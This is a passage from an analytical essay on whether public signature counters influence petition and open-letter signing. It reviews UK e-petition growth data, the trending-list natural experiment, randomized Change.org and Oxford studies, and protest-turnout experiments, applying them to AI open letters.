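A simple comparison would make visible totals look very effective even if they had no effect, because organisers decide whether to show a total and have an obvious motive to show a large one. All the statements that have passed 2,000 names show their totals, while those without a counter have about 1,000 names or fewer, or no published figure. Suppose ten statements go online, five end with 20,000 names and five with 500, and counters have no effect. If organisers display only totals above 5,000, statements with a counter will average 19,500 more signatures than those without.

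The missing figures are also a problem. Nobody outside Team Human can tell how fast its list grew until the organisers publish the total. If organisers publish hidden totals only when they are impressive, researchers will be able to study only the unusually successful lists from this group, which will bias the comparison in the other direction.

A comparison can show whether displaying the total affects signing only if the decision to display it doesn't depend on how well the letter is expected to do. The simplest method is to show the total to new visitors at random, give returning visitors the same version they saw before, and keep the rest of the page identical. The organiser then compares the share of visitors in each group who sign and confirm, which requires a record of visits as well as signatures.

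The experiment would also need about 15,000 visitors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 10 per cent signing without seeing a total and 11 per cent signing after seeing one. The two groups together would produce about 3,000 signatures. The superintelligence statement collected that many within hours, so the institute could have had an answer on launch day. The statement about Anthropic collected a little over 1,000 in its first week, which would have been too few.

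The results of even a large experiment would apply only to the totals that people saw. A total of 430 might discourage visitors from signing, even if 130,000 encourages them. The total rises over time as interest fades, so comparing visitors who saw 430 with those who saw 130,000 would mix up the effect of the total with the effect of fading interest. To separate them, the organiser would need to hide the total from some visitors on every day of the test. Some of those visitors will have seen the number in a newsletter or a headline anyway, which would make any effect look smaller than it is.

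An organiser who cannot run two versions of a page could show and hide the total in alternate hours, on a schedule fixed in advance. The Pro-Human coalition could also use past records, if it knows the hour its count first appeared and has visits and endorsements for the days before and after. A sudden change at that hour in the share of visitors who endorsed would be moderate evidence that showing the count affected signing, provided no email or news story came out at the same time.

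## UK government petitions: fast early growth, official targets and a list of trending petitions

Records of how the AI letters grew are scattered across newsletters, news stories and saved web pages. Government petition sites provide a far better record because each petition's page shows a public total that a program can read every day or hour. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have collected totals for tens of thousands of UK petitions, including the great majority that hardly anyone signed. But all of these petitions displayed their totals, so we can't tell from the data how many people would have signed if the totals had been hidden.

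### Growth on the 2011 site

The UK Cabinet Office opened a petition site in August 2011. Anyone with an email address and a UK postcode could start a petition or sign one, and petitions stayed open for a year. Each page showed the number of signatures but no names except the creator's. The government promised an official response at 10,000 signatures, and a petition with 100,000 could be considered for a debate in Parliament.

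Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (*Rapid rise and decay in petition signing*, 2017) recorded the signature total of every petition on the UK government petitions site each hour from 5 August 2011 to 22 February 2013. Their data cover 19,789 petitions and 7.3 million signatures. Half of the petitions received only one signature. About 4 per cent reached 1,000 signatures, 0.7 per cent reached 10,000, and 0.1 per cent, or roughly 20 petitions, reached 100,000.

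Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours. Government Digital Service's *e-petitions the first 100 days* (2011) reported that most petitions to reach 100,000 had done so within a week. That figure overstates how quickly petitions succeeded, because the site was only about three months old and slower ones had not yet had time to reach 100,000.

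Three thousand signatures are only 3 per cent of 100,000, so these petitions still had to grow more than thirtyfold after their tenth hour to reach that total. The early hours matter so much in this research because Yasseri and colleagues measured growth by multiplication, so going from 1 signature to 3,000 counts as much more growth than going from 3,000 to 100,000.

### A model of growth and fading outreach

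Yasseri and colleagues adapted a model that two other researchers, Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman, had used to describe how quickly readers lost interest in stories on the news-sharing site Digg. In the petition version,

N(t+1) = N(t)(1 + μr(t)).

Here N(t) is the number of signatures t hours after launch. The growth rate μ reflects how appealing each petition is. The outreach factor r(t) is the same for every petition on the site and falls as a petition ages. Each existing signature therefore brings in an average of μr(t) new ones during the next hour.

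Nobody can observe r(t) directly, so the researchers estimated it from all the petitions together. If a petition starts with one signature and grows by a small proportion each hour, multiplying the hours together gives approximately

log N(t) = μ[r(0) + r(1) + … + r(t−1)].

The average of log N(t) across the site therefore rises each hour in proportion to the outreach factor. Yasseri and colleagues divided each hour's rise by the average reached so far. This ratio fell to 0.1 per cent within 10 hours of launch on the UK site. It fell to the same level within 30 hours on We the People, the White House's petition site, where they tracked about 1,800 petitions. They concluded that a petition's fate is virtually set after a day or two.

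The 0.1 per cent applies to the logarithm of the total, not the total itself, so a petition with 3,000 signatures that grew at this pace would gain about 24 in the next hour. Even if the factor then stopped falling, the petition would have fewer than 12,000 signatures after a week. Petitions that reached 100,000 in a week must have grown much faster, so the average describes ordinary petitions better than the rare ones that succeed.

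To see how the model produces a plateau, suppose 100 people have already signed, μ is 1, and the outreach factor starts at 1 and halves every hour.

| Hour | Outreach factor | New signatures | Total at the end of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75 | 375 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 47 | 422 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 26 | 448 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 14 | 462 |

The total levels off at about 477, even if nobody looks at it and the supply of willing people is unlimited. Each signer might send the link to friends, who sign because a friend asked them to, and the outreach factor might fall because the link becomes less visible on social media.

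If μ were 2 instead of 1, the petition would slow down over the same few hours but level off at about 1,430, three times as high. The time at which a total levels off is therefore a poor guide to how popular the text is. In *Online movements spread explosively rather than diffusively*, Yasseri (2017) similarly concluded from the real data that the speed of these movements did not depend on how far they succeeded.

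The real outreach factor followed something close to a power law, rather than halving every hour. Under a power law, each doubling of a petition's age cuts the factor by about the same proportion. The factor therefore falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, so a few signatures keep arriving long after the petition opens.

### Why the researchers rejected the S-shaped curve

Many earlier writers on collective action expected growth to start slowly and follow an S-shaped curve, as in Schelling's account of critical mass. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

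N(t) = M/(1 + Be^(−Ct)),

where M is the final total, B sets how far below it the curve begins, and C sets the speed. Growth is fastest when half of the eventual signers have signed.

Yasseri and colleagues fitted this curve, and a more flexible version with two extra parameters, to the average growth of petitions on the site. Neither reproduced the very fast early growth. Their own model fitted better, even though it had three adjustable parameters, one fewer than the flexible S-curve. Yasseri recalled that the team had spent about three years trying to find an S-shaped function that matched the data, without success.

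This is good evidence that successful petitions do not usually go through a long, quiet period before taking off, but much weaker evidence against Granovetter's thresholds. If enough people will sign whatever the total is, growth is fastest on the first day even though others are waiting for a higher total. Yasseri and colleagues accept that many people have low thresholds because signing takes so little effort, and think the organiser's main difficulty is reaching those people in time.

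Some petitions do not follow the average curve. In Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Pascal Jürgens found that some successful petitions gained most of their signatures well after launch. Chan, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Message or the Messenger?*, studied 3,682 petitions on We the People, of which only 59 reached 100,000 signatures. Among those 59 petitions, 68 per cent gained more signatures on their second day than on their first, compared with 38 per cent of the rest. A petition that is still speeding up on its second day departs from the average pattern of immediate decline, but it also differs from one that takes weeks to reach critical mass.

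### The earlier Downing Street site

Before 2011, people could petition the UK government through the website of 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office. *Petition Growth and Success Rates* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) uses daily signature totals for 8,326 petitions on that site, recorded from February 2009 until it closed in spring 2011. The government promised a response to petitions that reached 500 signatures, but 94 per cent did not reach that number.

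Of the 534 petitions that reached 500 signatures, 230 did so on the day they started. The median time was two days, but the mean was 8.4 days because a few petitions took far longer. Thirty-one took more than 30 days, including five that took more than four months.

The number of signatures on the first day also significantly predicted the final total. Part of this link is automatic, since the final total includes the first day's signatures. If a petition collects 600 signatures on its first day and 50 afterwards, the first day predicts the total mainly because it makes up most of it.

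Petitions stayed active for a median of 27 days and a mean of 57, much longer than these figures might suggest. Hale and colleagues counted each petition as active until its last signature, so one that gained 400 signatures on its first day and one more on its twenty-seventh would count as active for 27 days. These long active periods are compatible with an outreach factor that collapses within hours, because most of the later days brought few signatures or none. Growth came in bursts, with long spells of almost no change and a few large jumps.

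So a few new signatures months after an AI letter's launch do not show that it still has momentum. A large late rise, such as the doubling of the superintelligence statement's total early in 2026, would be unusual for a petition unless new publicity or a batch of added signatures caused it.

### Sharing, or the influence of the number

Hale, Margetts and Yasseri offered two explanations for why the first day matters. A petition may spread through social networks, with each signer telling others. Or people with low thresholds, who will sign when few others have, may go first, and the visible total may then encourage people with higher thresholds to follow. Only the second explanation requires a visible total, because it relies on positive feedback from that number.

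The growth model cannot distinguish them. Suppose V(t) people visit the page in a given hour, regardless of how many have already signed, and the share who sign is kN(t), proportional to the total they see. There are then kV(t)N(t) new signatures in that hour, which is the same equation as before if kV(t) equals μr(t).

The signature counts in the table's example could therefore also arise if every visitor reacted to the total. In this version, the page draws 10,000 visitors in the first hour, when the total is 100 and 1 per cent of visitors sign. It draws 5,000 in the second hour, when the total is 200 and 2 per cent sign, and 2,500 in the third, when the total is 300 and 3 per cent sign. The new signatures are still 100, 100 and 75. A higher total makes visitors much more likely to sign, and growth slows only because fewer people visit.

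Yasseri and colleagues see a feedback loop in the early growth, but their claim that people respond to the number of signatures relies on separate experiments, which Margetts and Hale helped run. They describe their model as only one of many that could fit. They add that the falling outreach factor could reflect a lack of sharing or a shortage of people who have yet to sign.

Site records suggest that sharing matters a lot. Between December 2012 and April 2014, close to 40 per cent of visits to the UK site came from Facebook and another 10 per cent from Twitter. But people who follow a friend's link also see the signature total, so both the friend and the total may have influenced them.

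News coverage can also bring in signers regardless of how many people have already signed. Chan and colleagues simulated petitions that grew through both occasional broadcasts and constant person-to-person sharing. In the simulations, as in the real data, petitions that peaked later tended to end with more signatures, so a late peak can arise without anyone reacting to a total.

More detailed records of sharing would only partly explain why people sign. *Tweeting for the Cause* (2021) compared about a million tweets with the signatures on more than 11,000 UK petitions, but tweets don't include links shared by email or private message. Even a complete list of shared links would not show why a visitor signed after opening one.

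### What happened at official targets

An official target makes the influence of a signature total easier to see, because it gives one total a meaning that the totals just below it lack. On the 2011 site, petitions rarely grew much further after passing the target of 100,000 signatures.

Vidgen and Yasseri (2019), in *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government*, found a similar effect among 10,950 petitions from 2015 to 2017 on the site that replaced the earlier one. The targets were still 10,000 and 100,000 signatures. Up to 10,000 signatures, the share of petitions that reached each size followed a power law with an exponent of 1.42, so about 38 of every 100 petitions that reached a given size went on to reach ten times that size. The share fell faster beyond 10,000 signatures, and faster still beyond 100,000.

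If the earlier pattern had continued, about 185 of the 486 petitions that reached 10,000 signatures would have gone on to reach 100,000, but only 65 did.

The best evidence that the targets caused the break is that it moved when the government changed them. On the Downing Street site, Hale, Margetts and Yasseri found the break at 500 signatures, the target at the time. On the later site, 500 was not an official target, and the pattern showed no visible change there. If petitions ran out of supporters at a certain size, the break should have stayed roughly where it was.

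Vidgen and Yasseri suggest two explanations. A petition's creator may campaign less after reaching a target, so fewer people hear about it. Alternatively, visitors may have less reason to sign because they believe the petition has already succeeded. The total itself puts visitors off only in the second case, though in the first it affects signing indirectly, through the creator.

Vidgen and Yasseri had only the final total for each petition, so they could not tell the two explanations apart. They would have needed to know whether, after a petition reached a target, fewer people visited it or a smaller share of visitors signed.

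People may also try harder just before a target. Psychologists call this the goal-gradient effect, after experiments in which rats ran faster as they neared food. Chan and colleagues believe it influenced signing on We the People, where petitions had 30 days to reach 100,000 signatures. Many petitions gained a burst of signatures just before the deadline. Petitions gained fewer signatures after reaching the target, and those that missed the deadline also slowed abruptly.

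Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that signers pay attention to a petition's progress. That is plausible, but organisers also watch the total and the date. A last appeal to a mailing list on day 29 would produce the same burst, even if the recipients didn't know how many others had signed.

Some petitions grew far beyond both targets. In the 2015–17 data, a petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union gained 4.15 million signatures, and one against a state visit by Donald Trump gained 1.86 million. Vidgen and Yasseri attribute most of these exceptions to heavy media coverage after the petitions passed the targets. Meeting a target therefore does not stop people from signing if a petition reaches enough of them and they care about the issue. The referendum petition was also a month old when the vote took place, so most of its signatures presumably came long after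 the first day or two, which should have decided how well it did.

None of the three AI letters had an official target, so nothing changed when the pause letter passed 10,000 signatures or the superintelligence statement passed 100,000. The breaks in the petition data therefore can't explain where the letters levelled off. They do show that a target can affect signing when reaching it has consequences, which may matter for campaigns that set their own targets, such as Ekō's.

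### The list of trending petitions

In late March 2012, the Cabinet Office added a list of "trending" petitions to the homepage of its site. The list showed the six petitions with the most new signatures in the past hour, in two columns of three, and visitors could click to see six more. In *How digital design shapes political participation*, Hale, John and colleagues (2018) used this change, which they had not arranged, as a natural experiment and compared signing before and after it. They expected the list either to increase total signatures or to shift signatures from other petitions to the trending ones.

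The researchers first plotted the cumulative number of signatures across the whole site from 1 January to 1 July 2012. They fitted two straight lines to it, one for each side of a break date, and chose the date that gave the best fit, which was 26 March. The site gained 11,846 signatures a day before then and 7,308 a day afterwards, a fall of 38 per cent.

The trending list probably did not cause this fall. It is missing from a saved copy of the homepage from 27 March, a day after the estimated break, but appears in a copy from 30 March. Interest in the site had also been declining since its launch the previous autumn, when people created many petitions. The estimated date of the break also changed if the data started before November 2011 or ran past July 2012.

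An earlier working paper, *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2014), compared the three months before the trending list was introduced with the three months after. It found an average of 9,500 signatures a day before and 9,300 after, a difference that could easily be chance. These averages are hard to reconcile with the later ones, which cover nearly the same months, but neither analysis found an increase. The list could still have had a small positive effect that the general decline in signing concealed.

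The distribution of signatures did change. The researchers measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every petition receives the same number of signatures and approaches 1 if one petition receives them all. The weekly coefficient averaged 0.85 over the three months before the change and 0.92 over the three months after it. The number of petitions with more than 100,000 signatures rose from 3 to 14. The working paper, which used four-day periods, found a smaller rise in the coefficient, from 0.82 to 0.85. Hale and colleagues concluded that the most popular petitions had gained at the expense of the others.

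Part of the rise in the coefficient may be due to growth in the number of open petitions. Petitions stayed open for a year and the site was less than a year old, so that number was still growing. If it grew by 30 per cent between the two periods and none of the additional petitions gained any signatures, including them in the calculation would raise the coefficient from 0.85 to about 0.88, even if the list had no effect. Hale and colleagues mention the growing number of petitions but point out that attention goes mainly to new ones, and that people were creating fewer of those.

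They also compared petitions in neighbouring positions on the list. This is a better test because both petitions were on the homepage at the same moment, so a general decline in interest affects both. The petition in first place gained 66 to 74 more signatures in an hour than the one in second place. The list did not cause most of this gap, since a petition reached first place because people were already signing it faster.

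To allow for that, the researchers subtracted each petition's hourly average over the 18 hours before it appeared on the list. First place's advantage over second shrank to between 3.8 and 11.3 signatures an hour, and third place's advantage over fourth was between 0.2 and 2.1. No other difference between neighbouring positions was statistically significant, even between sixth place, which every visitor to the homepage could see, and seventh, which required a click.

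Even the smaller figures may partly reflect momentum. A petition that has just climbed to first place is usually speeding up, so its average growth rate over the past 18 hours understates how fast it would have grown anyway. Momentum does not easily explain why third place did better than fourth while second did no better than third, but the layout does. First and third place were both in the left-hand column, and eye-tracking studies of search pages have found that people look at the top result and then skim down the left side.

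A petition's position on the list therefore probably affected how many people signed it, at least near the top. A few extra signatures an hour would not alone take a petition to 100,000, but one that stayed in first place for several days could gain several hundred. Some of those signers might also have shared it.

### How many people saw the list

The list could affect only people who visited the homepage, and most visitors went straight to a particular petition. According to site records from December 2012 to April 2014, 3.5 per cent of visits began at the homepage. Of those, 44 per cent came from Google, 6 per cent from Facebook and 30 per cent from people who typed the address, used a bookmark or clicked a link in an email. Other visitors reached the homepage later, sometimes after signing a petition. In all, about 40 per cent of visits with at least one click passed through the homepage.

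Hale and colleagues call some of these people "aimless petitioners" because they wanted to sign something but had not decided what. If such a person planned to sign two petitions, the list could change which two they chose without leading them to sign a third. This would explain why the list changed how signatures were distributed among petitions but did not increase the total.

The researchers then estimated the largest effect the list could have had by assuming that everyone who saw the homepage signed one of the top few petitions. In that case, the Gini coefficient could rise by about (1 − 0.85) × 0.40, or 0.06. The actual rise was 0.07, so they concluded that the list influenced almost everyone who saw it.

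That conclusion is too strong. A rise greater than the estimated maximum suggests that something besides the list contributed, such as the growing number of open petitions. The estimate is also rough, because the visitor figures come from a later period than the signatures. In the working paper, Hale and colleagues had put the share of visits that passed through the homepage at 20 per cent instead of 40, which halves the maximum.

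### What the list can and cannot tell us about a running total

The experiment tested what happened when officials made a few petitions easier to find and presented them as popular. It did not compare pages with and without a public total, because every petition on the site had one both before and after March 2012.

If a petition at the top of the list gains signatures, it is hard to tell whether its popularity impressed visitors or they simply saw it first. If the Cabinet Office had listed six petitions at random, without any figures, those petitions might have gained signatures too. The list also showed each petition's signatures in the past hour and its total so far, and according to the working paper, it may be difficult to tell which of the two figures mattered.

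Visitors to an AI letter also face a different choice. An aimless petitioner on the government site chose among thousands of petitions, so a popularity figure that made one more attractive could draw signatures away from the rest. Someone who opens the superintelligence statement sees only one text and decides whether to sign it. A popularity figure may be quite effective at steering people who have already decided to sign something but have little effect on people who have not.

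The officials who added the list expected it to bring in more signatures without affecting which petitions people signed, but the opposite happened. They could have tested this by showing the list to a random half of visitors, a method the Government Digital Service already used for other purposes, but they introduced the list for everyone at once.

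## Experiments that changed the number people saw

Researchers can separate the influence of a total from the popularity of a petition by randomly choosing which number people see. On Change.org, petitions that started with more signatures attracted slightly more signers. At Oxford, people were more willing to sign when they read that over a million others had signed, but totals in the range of the AI letters made no clear difference. In two experiments on street protests, people became less likely to march when they expected higher turnout.

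### Adding signatures on Change.org

In an experiment published in 2014, researchers added 12 signatures to a random half of 200 political petitions that other people had recently posted on Change.org. Over the next two weeks, those petitions gained an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the rest. That is a third more, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 per cent of the time (p = 0.079), which is above the 5 per cent threshold researchers usually use for statistical significance.

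Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues argued in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016) that the experiment may have been too small. The petitions also differed greatly from one another, which made any effect harder to see. The team therefore wrote 400 similar petitions. Each asked a US state government to reduce economic inequality by raising taxes, with one petition for every combination of 50 states, four taxes and two arguments (that inequality is wrong, or that it is bad for the economy).

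The researchers launched four petitions a day for 100 days. As soon as a petition went online, 5, 23, 41 or 59 volunteers signed it. The volunteers were 60 students and academics at Stony Brook University who supported all the petitions, so none of the signatures were false.

The site's rules set the range of starting signatures. A petition needed five to appear on the list of recent petitions, and Change.org allowed the team to automate no more than 60. All 400 petitions therefore qualified for the recent list, but none started with nearly enough signatures for the homepage or the list of popular petitions, so a petition with 59 signatures was no easier to find than one with five. This avoids the main difficulty with the UK government's trending list, where popular petitions were also easier to find.

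The 2014 experiment may not have had this advantage. If the five-signature rule already applied then, 12 extra signatures could have moved some new petitions onto the recent list, where more people would have seen them. Part of the gap would then come from extra visitors rather than from the signature count they saw.

The table gives the average number of further signatures per petition in the 2016 experiment. The middle column is the difference between the other two averages.

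| Starting signatures | From people who signed one petition | From people who signed several | All further signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 3.66 | 4.13 |
| 23 | 0.51 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 41 | 0.62 | 3.71 | 4.33 |
| 59 | 0.81 | 3.68 | 4.49 |

Most of the signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one who signed 321. These repeat signers seem to have ignored the total. Among people who signed only one petition, the number of signatures rose with each increase in the total shown. The differences between the four groups are significant for these single-petition signers (p = 0.026), but not when the repeat signers are included (p = 0.356).

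Van de Rijt and colleagues think repeat signers probably did not judge each petition separately, so the other signers provide a better test. That is reasonable, and people who sign a single petition are also more like visitors to an AI letter, who find only one text to sign. But the result is significant only when repeat signers are excluded, and it then rests on just 241 people. Each group had 100 petitions, so the averages correspond to totals of 47, 51, 62 and 81 signatures.

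Both experiments compared a small signature total with a slightly larger one. Every petition showed a total, so an organiser can't learn from either experiment what would happen if a page showed none.

### Is the effect large or small?

Between the lowest and highest groups, starting signatures rose by 54 and further signatures by 0.34. That is one extra signature for about every 159 added at the start, which van de Rijt and colleagues round to 150. They consider this effect too small to make much difference to a campaign's success, even for far more popular petitions.

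The wording of a petition mattered about as much as the number of signatures displayed. Petitions for a tax on millionaires drew 0.37 more single signers, on average, than petitions to raise the tax on capital gains. Adding about 59 signatures to the displayed total would have produced the same increase.

In relative terms the effect looks much larger, since 0.81 is 72 per cent more than 0.47. The absolute and relative differences seem to conflict because so few people signed any of these petitions. If 100 people saw each petition, for example, 0.47 per cent of them signed when the total started at 5, and 0.81 per cent when it started at 59. The higher starting total would then have added about a third of a signature per petition. At the same signing rates, a page with a million visitors would collect 4,700 signatures in the first case and 8,100 in the second, a difference of 3,400.

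The figure of 150 therefore comes from petitions that hardly anyone read. It doesn't show that the effect would stay marginal for a letter with a large audience, so the team's conclusion on this point goes further than its evidence. In the 2014 experiment, 12 added signatures brought in 0.58 more, or one for every 21 rather than every 150, although that increase may have been due to chance.

The strength of positive feedback also depends on the size of the audience. In the 2016 experiment, 1,000 starting signatures would lead to about six more, and those six would lead to almost none. With 100 times as many visitors and the same response from each, 1,000 signatures would lead to 630 more, then about 400, then 250, eventually adding some 1,700. This total assumes that every new signature appears before most of the visitors arrive, but on a real letter many appear after the busiest days, when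 few people are left to see them.

The 72 per cent figure is a rough estimate, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 150 per cent if the 241 single signers decided independently of one another. The percentage is also much lower when repeat signers are included. The absolute gain is then almost unchanged, at 0.36 signatures, but this is only 9 per cent of the 4.13 that petitions in the lowest group received. For a letter whose visitors have mostly made up their minds, the increase would be closer to 9 per cent than to 72.

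### Why the result does not extend to 30,000 signatures

The pause letter has shown totals above 30,000, and the superintelligence statement totals above 100,000. Predicting the effect of such totals from an experiment that went no higher than 59 requires an assumption about how the effect changes as the number grows. Three simple assumptions lead to very different predictions.

| Assumption about larger totals | Change in signing when the total goes from 30,000 to 100,000 |
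|---|---|
| Each displayed signature adds the same amount | More than triples |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same percentage | Rises by about 30 per cent |
| Visitors stop responding somewhere above 59 | None |

The first assumption cannot be right for most pages, because it implies that a petition showing 30,000 signatures would attract over 400 times as many signers as one showing five. If 1 per cent of visitors sign when they see a total of five, more than 400 per cent would have to sign when they see 30,000.

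The second assumption is possible. When the number shown rose roughly twelvefold, from 5 to 59, signing rose by 72 per cent, or about 66 per cent for each tenfold increase. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer the second assumption to the third. The gains grew with each step of 18 signatures, from 0.04 to 0.11 to 0.19, whereas the second assumption implies that they should shrink. With so few signers, chance could easily explain the growth in gains.

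Visitors may also respond differently to small and large totals. Five signatures could all come from a petition's author and a few relatives, while 59 probably include some strangers. Someone who sees 30,000 signatures on a letter already knows that strangers support it, so a rise to 100,000 would have to affect them in some other way. It might persuade them that the letter could succeed, or that nobody needs their name.

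### The Oxford experiment

An earlier experiment by Margetts and colleagues used much larger numbers and included people who saw no number. In a pilot, 47 people considered six petitions from the Downing Street website. The total had a significant effect on signing for only one petition, the only one with more than a million signatures. The team therefore set one million as the minimum for a "high" number in the main experiment.

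For that experiment, 668 people from a database of volunteers took part online. They considered petitions on six international issues, in random order, and said whether they would sign each one. To say yes, they had to enter their name, email address and postal address. This did not count as signing, but they could follow a link afterwards to sign. Each person received £6 to £8 and could donate 20p of it to each cause, and the researchers matched these donations.

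A control group of 173 people saw the petitions without any totals. The other 495 saw two petitions with low totals, two with medium and two with high. The researchers took the totals from real petitions on the same issues. The last row of the table gives the average share willing to sign.

| Issue | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights in Tibet | 76 | 1,189 | 1,682,242 |
| Ban on cluster bombs | 7 | 330,000 | 1,200,000 |
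| Humpback whaling | 98 | 57,299 | 1,082,808 |
| Protection for Darfur | 16 | 5,978 | 1,001,012 |
| Global climate deal | 53 | 575,000 | 2,600,053 |
| Fairer trade rules | 25 | 22,777 | 17,800,244 |
| Willing to sign, all issues | 60.6% | 63.4% | 66.7% |

The figure in the control group was 61.5 per cent, so high totals raised it by 5.2 percentage points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). Medium totals raised it by 1.9 points and low totals reduced it by 0.9, but either difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a very large total encourages signing, but offers hardly any evidence that a small one discourages it.

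The running totals of the pause letter and the superintelligence statement have always been in the medium range, between 100 and one million. On a rough calculation that treats each answer as independent, the true effect of medium totals could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 6. The experiment was too small to show whether totals like those of the letters have no effect or an effect as large as that of the high totals.

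For the same reason, one million is probably not a tipping point. Margetts and colleagues place one there because only the high totals had a statistically significant effect. But the high totals beat the medium ones by only 3.3 points, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Willingness to sign may just as well rise gradually with the total, and the effect may be large enough to detect only at the high totals.

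A gradual rise should also appear within each range, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among the medium totals, people signed slightly more often when the number was larger, though the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.077). There was no such pattern among the high totals, which ranged from one million to nearly 18 million. Comparisons within the medium range are hard to interpret because each issue had only one medium total. The largest, 575,000, was for the climate petition, which people may have signed more readily because of its subject, since 92 per cent of participants already agreed with it.

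If a million is a threshold, the reason is unclear. Margetts and colleagues suggest that the number may just be memorable and likely to attract media attention. They also mention a British petition against road charges, which gained 1.8 million signatures and seems to have helped defeat the plan. People who remembered it might have treated 1.8 million as a rough goal, and a million as evidence that a petition was well on its way to reaching it. People might judge an AI letter quite differently, since no earlier letter has set a comparable standard of success.

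The high totals did not significantly affect donations. People donated in about 40 per cent of the choices and promised to sign in 63 per cent. A large number may therefore persuade people to do something easy without making them care much more about the cause. *Activating Change* (Afridi, Basistha and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that providing information and correcting people's overly low beliefs about others increased petition signing, but not donations or video watching.

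The Oxford and Change.org results look further apart than they are because the share of people who signed was so different. More than six in ten Oxford participants were willing to sign without seeing any total, so a rise of 72 per cent was impossible. They were also in a paid study and had to consider every petition. People on Change.org could ignore a petition, and a low number may have led some to do so before reading the text.

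The superintelligence statement gained about 65,000 signatures in its first nine days. If seeing its total had the same proportional effect as the medium totals in the Oxford experiment, about 2,000 of those people would not have signed without seeing it. The uncertainty around that estimate runs from about 2,500 signatures lost to nearly 6,000 gained. These figures are only an illustration, since people who reach a letter through a news story may respond very differently from paid volunteers.

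### When larger numbers discourage people

Some of the best evidence that numbers can put people off taking part comes from Hong Kong. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues emailed the undergraduates of a Hong Kong university in June 2016 about the pro-democracy march held every 1 July. The students said whether they planned to go and guessed how many of the others did. About 17 per cent were planning to go or thought it more likely than not that they would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks later, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

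Students who had guessed less than 17 per cent raised their forecast of student turnout by about 4.5 points after hearing the figure, compared with similar students who did not hear it. Those who had guessed more lowered their forecast by about 9.5 points. The table shows how many went, with counts worked out from the percentages in the paper.

| Student's earlier guess | Did not hear the figure | Heard the figure |
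|---|---|---|
| Below 17 per cent | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) |
| Above 17 per cent | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) |

Students were less likely to march if they learned that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely to if they learned that fewer did. Combining both groups, Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced a student's chance of going by about 0.55 percentage points. They warn against taking the figure too literally, because the information also changed what students expected the rest of the city to do.

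The result makes it unlikely that students were trying to please the researchers, which is a common objection. If they had been, they would probably have copied whatever seemed popular, but they did the opposite. The small numbers are a more serious concern, since only 37 of the 1,234 students marched. If four rather than one of the 113 uninformed students with high guesses had marched, the gap in that group would have shrunk from 6.4 points to 3.7.

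A larger experiment in Germany had a similar result. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before the climate strike of 20 September 2019. They told a randomly chosen two-thirds that about a third of respondents in their city were planning, or leaning towards, taking part. About 11 per cent of the sample later reported taking part. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced a person's chance of taking part by about 0.67 points. The information changed expectations by around five points, so it changed participation by about three points in the opposite direction.

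A technical problem delayed the final survey until December, nearly three months after the strike. People may have misremembered, though this would bias the result only if the information they had received affected their memory. The estimate also assumes that the information affected participation only by changing expected turnout. Statistical checks gave no reason to reject that assumption, but they cannot prove it.

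The German data also show why researchers need to assign the information at random. Overall, people who expected a larger turnout were slightly more likely to take part. Someone who cares about the climate probably has friends who do too, and so expects many people to come. Likewise, if a survey found that signers of the AI letters gave higher estimates of the total than other people did, this could merely mean that they knew more people who had signed.

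### Contrary results

Other studies of protest suggest the opposite, and Jarke-Neuert and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They cite a study of Chile's 2011 school protests, in which pupils were more likely to skip school when others in their network did. They also cite research from Africa in which mobile phone coverage helped protests grow during economic downturns, apparently because people were more willing to join when their neighbours did.

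These studies measured more than people's response to a number. Cantoni and colleagues point out that people with phones or protesting classmates also learn when and where to meet and why others are angry. Their own experiment and the German one come closer to isolating the effect of expected turnout. But results differ even when experiments change only the forecast, as left- and right-leaning supporters at rival German demonstrations responded in opposite ways.

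The purpose of a protest may explain some of these differences. Cantoni and colleagues expect larger numbers to discourage people from joining mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some dissent. Each march in such a movement is one of many, and supporters can leave it to others once enough are going. In a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail, people have more reason to stay away unless many others join. An open letter is more like a march in a long campaign, since nobody expects it to settle the matter by itself.

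The effect of seeing a total also depends on what people expected. The Hong Kong researchers could see an effect because they had asked every student for a guess beforehand. If they had compared only the average turnout of informed and uninformed students, the two opposite responses would largely have cancelled out. Neither the Oxford team nor the Change.org team asked people what total they expected. The weak average effect of medium totals at Oxford could therefore hide a stronger positive response from people who expected fewer signatures and a negative one from people who expected more.

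The total on an AI letter's page could likewise encourage some visitors to sign and discourage others. A total of 130,000 may impress someone who thought hardly anyone worried about superintelligence, but disappoint someone who had seen Prince Harry's name on the news and assumed millions had signed. If these effects cancelled out, an organiser who randomly hid the total from some visitors might find no average difference in signing, even though seeing the total had changed many visitors' minds.

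### Why marching differs from signing

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for their result, with some evidence for each. First, students may have seen a large turnout as a shared benefit that others could provide, and the more altruistic students were more likely to march. Second, students thought that a larger protest was more likely to lead to a violent crackdown, although they also thought it was more likely to succeed. Third, some may have wanted to show their commitment, which is easier in a small crowd. Students who joined after learning that fewer people were going had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than the other marchers did.

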